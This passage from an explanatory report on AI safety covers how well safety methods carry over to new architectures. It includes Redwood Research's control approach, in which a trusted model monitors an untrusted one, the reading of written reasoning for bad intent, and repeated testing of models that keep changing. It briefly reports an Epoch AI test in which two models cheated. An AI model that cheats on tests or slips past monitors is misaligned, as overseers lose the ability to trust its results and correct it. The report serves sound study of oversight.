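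He told Wiblin in 2025 that an unexpected leap in capability from one model to the next still seemed unlikely. He thought progress was smooth relative to the computation and labour that go into it, even if both later grow very fast. He based this partly on benchmark scores since 2020, a period in which every leading system was a transformer trained on human text. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the kind of replacement that Byrnes has in mind.

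The Epoch AI test is a small example of what Shah hopes for. Two models cheated, and their own records showed it, at a time when the only harm was a misleading report. But seeing a problem early doesn't guarantee that developers will fix it. Language models have confidently stated falsehoods for years, where everyone could see it. Shah also told Wiblin that a model like Gemini has to satisfy perhaps a hundred constraints at once, and that a safety change can violate constraints nobody had thought of. His team now finds it harder to put obvious improvements into the product than to decide what they should be.

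How well safety work transfers also depends on the method. Redwood Research, whose work on AI control influenced Shah's team, studies how developers can use a model they don't trust, for instance by having a trusted model check what it does. This approach depends mostly on the system's actions and should still work fairly well after a change of architecture, provided the new system isn't much more capable than its monitor. Other methods depend on particular features of language models. Developers can read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions, and Shah's median guess is that this will keep working for another four or five years. It would be little use with H-JEPA, which plans in lists of numbers. Removing harmful material from the pretraining data would do nothing for an agent like Sutton's, which has no pretraining.

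Some of these methods could fail after a repair, even without a new paradigm. Shah thinks that a model's tendency to misbehave can change a good deal from one version to the next, so developers should test for present-day harms before every launch. Suppose the firm from the start of this report gets a bookkeeping model that learns on the job by changing its parameters every night. By Friday, the model would differ slightly from the one that passed its tests on Monday, so its developer would have to keep testing it for as long as the firm used it.
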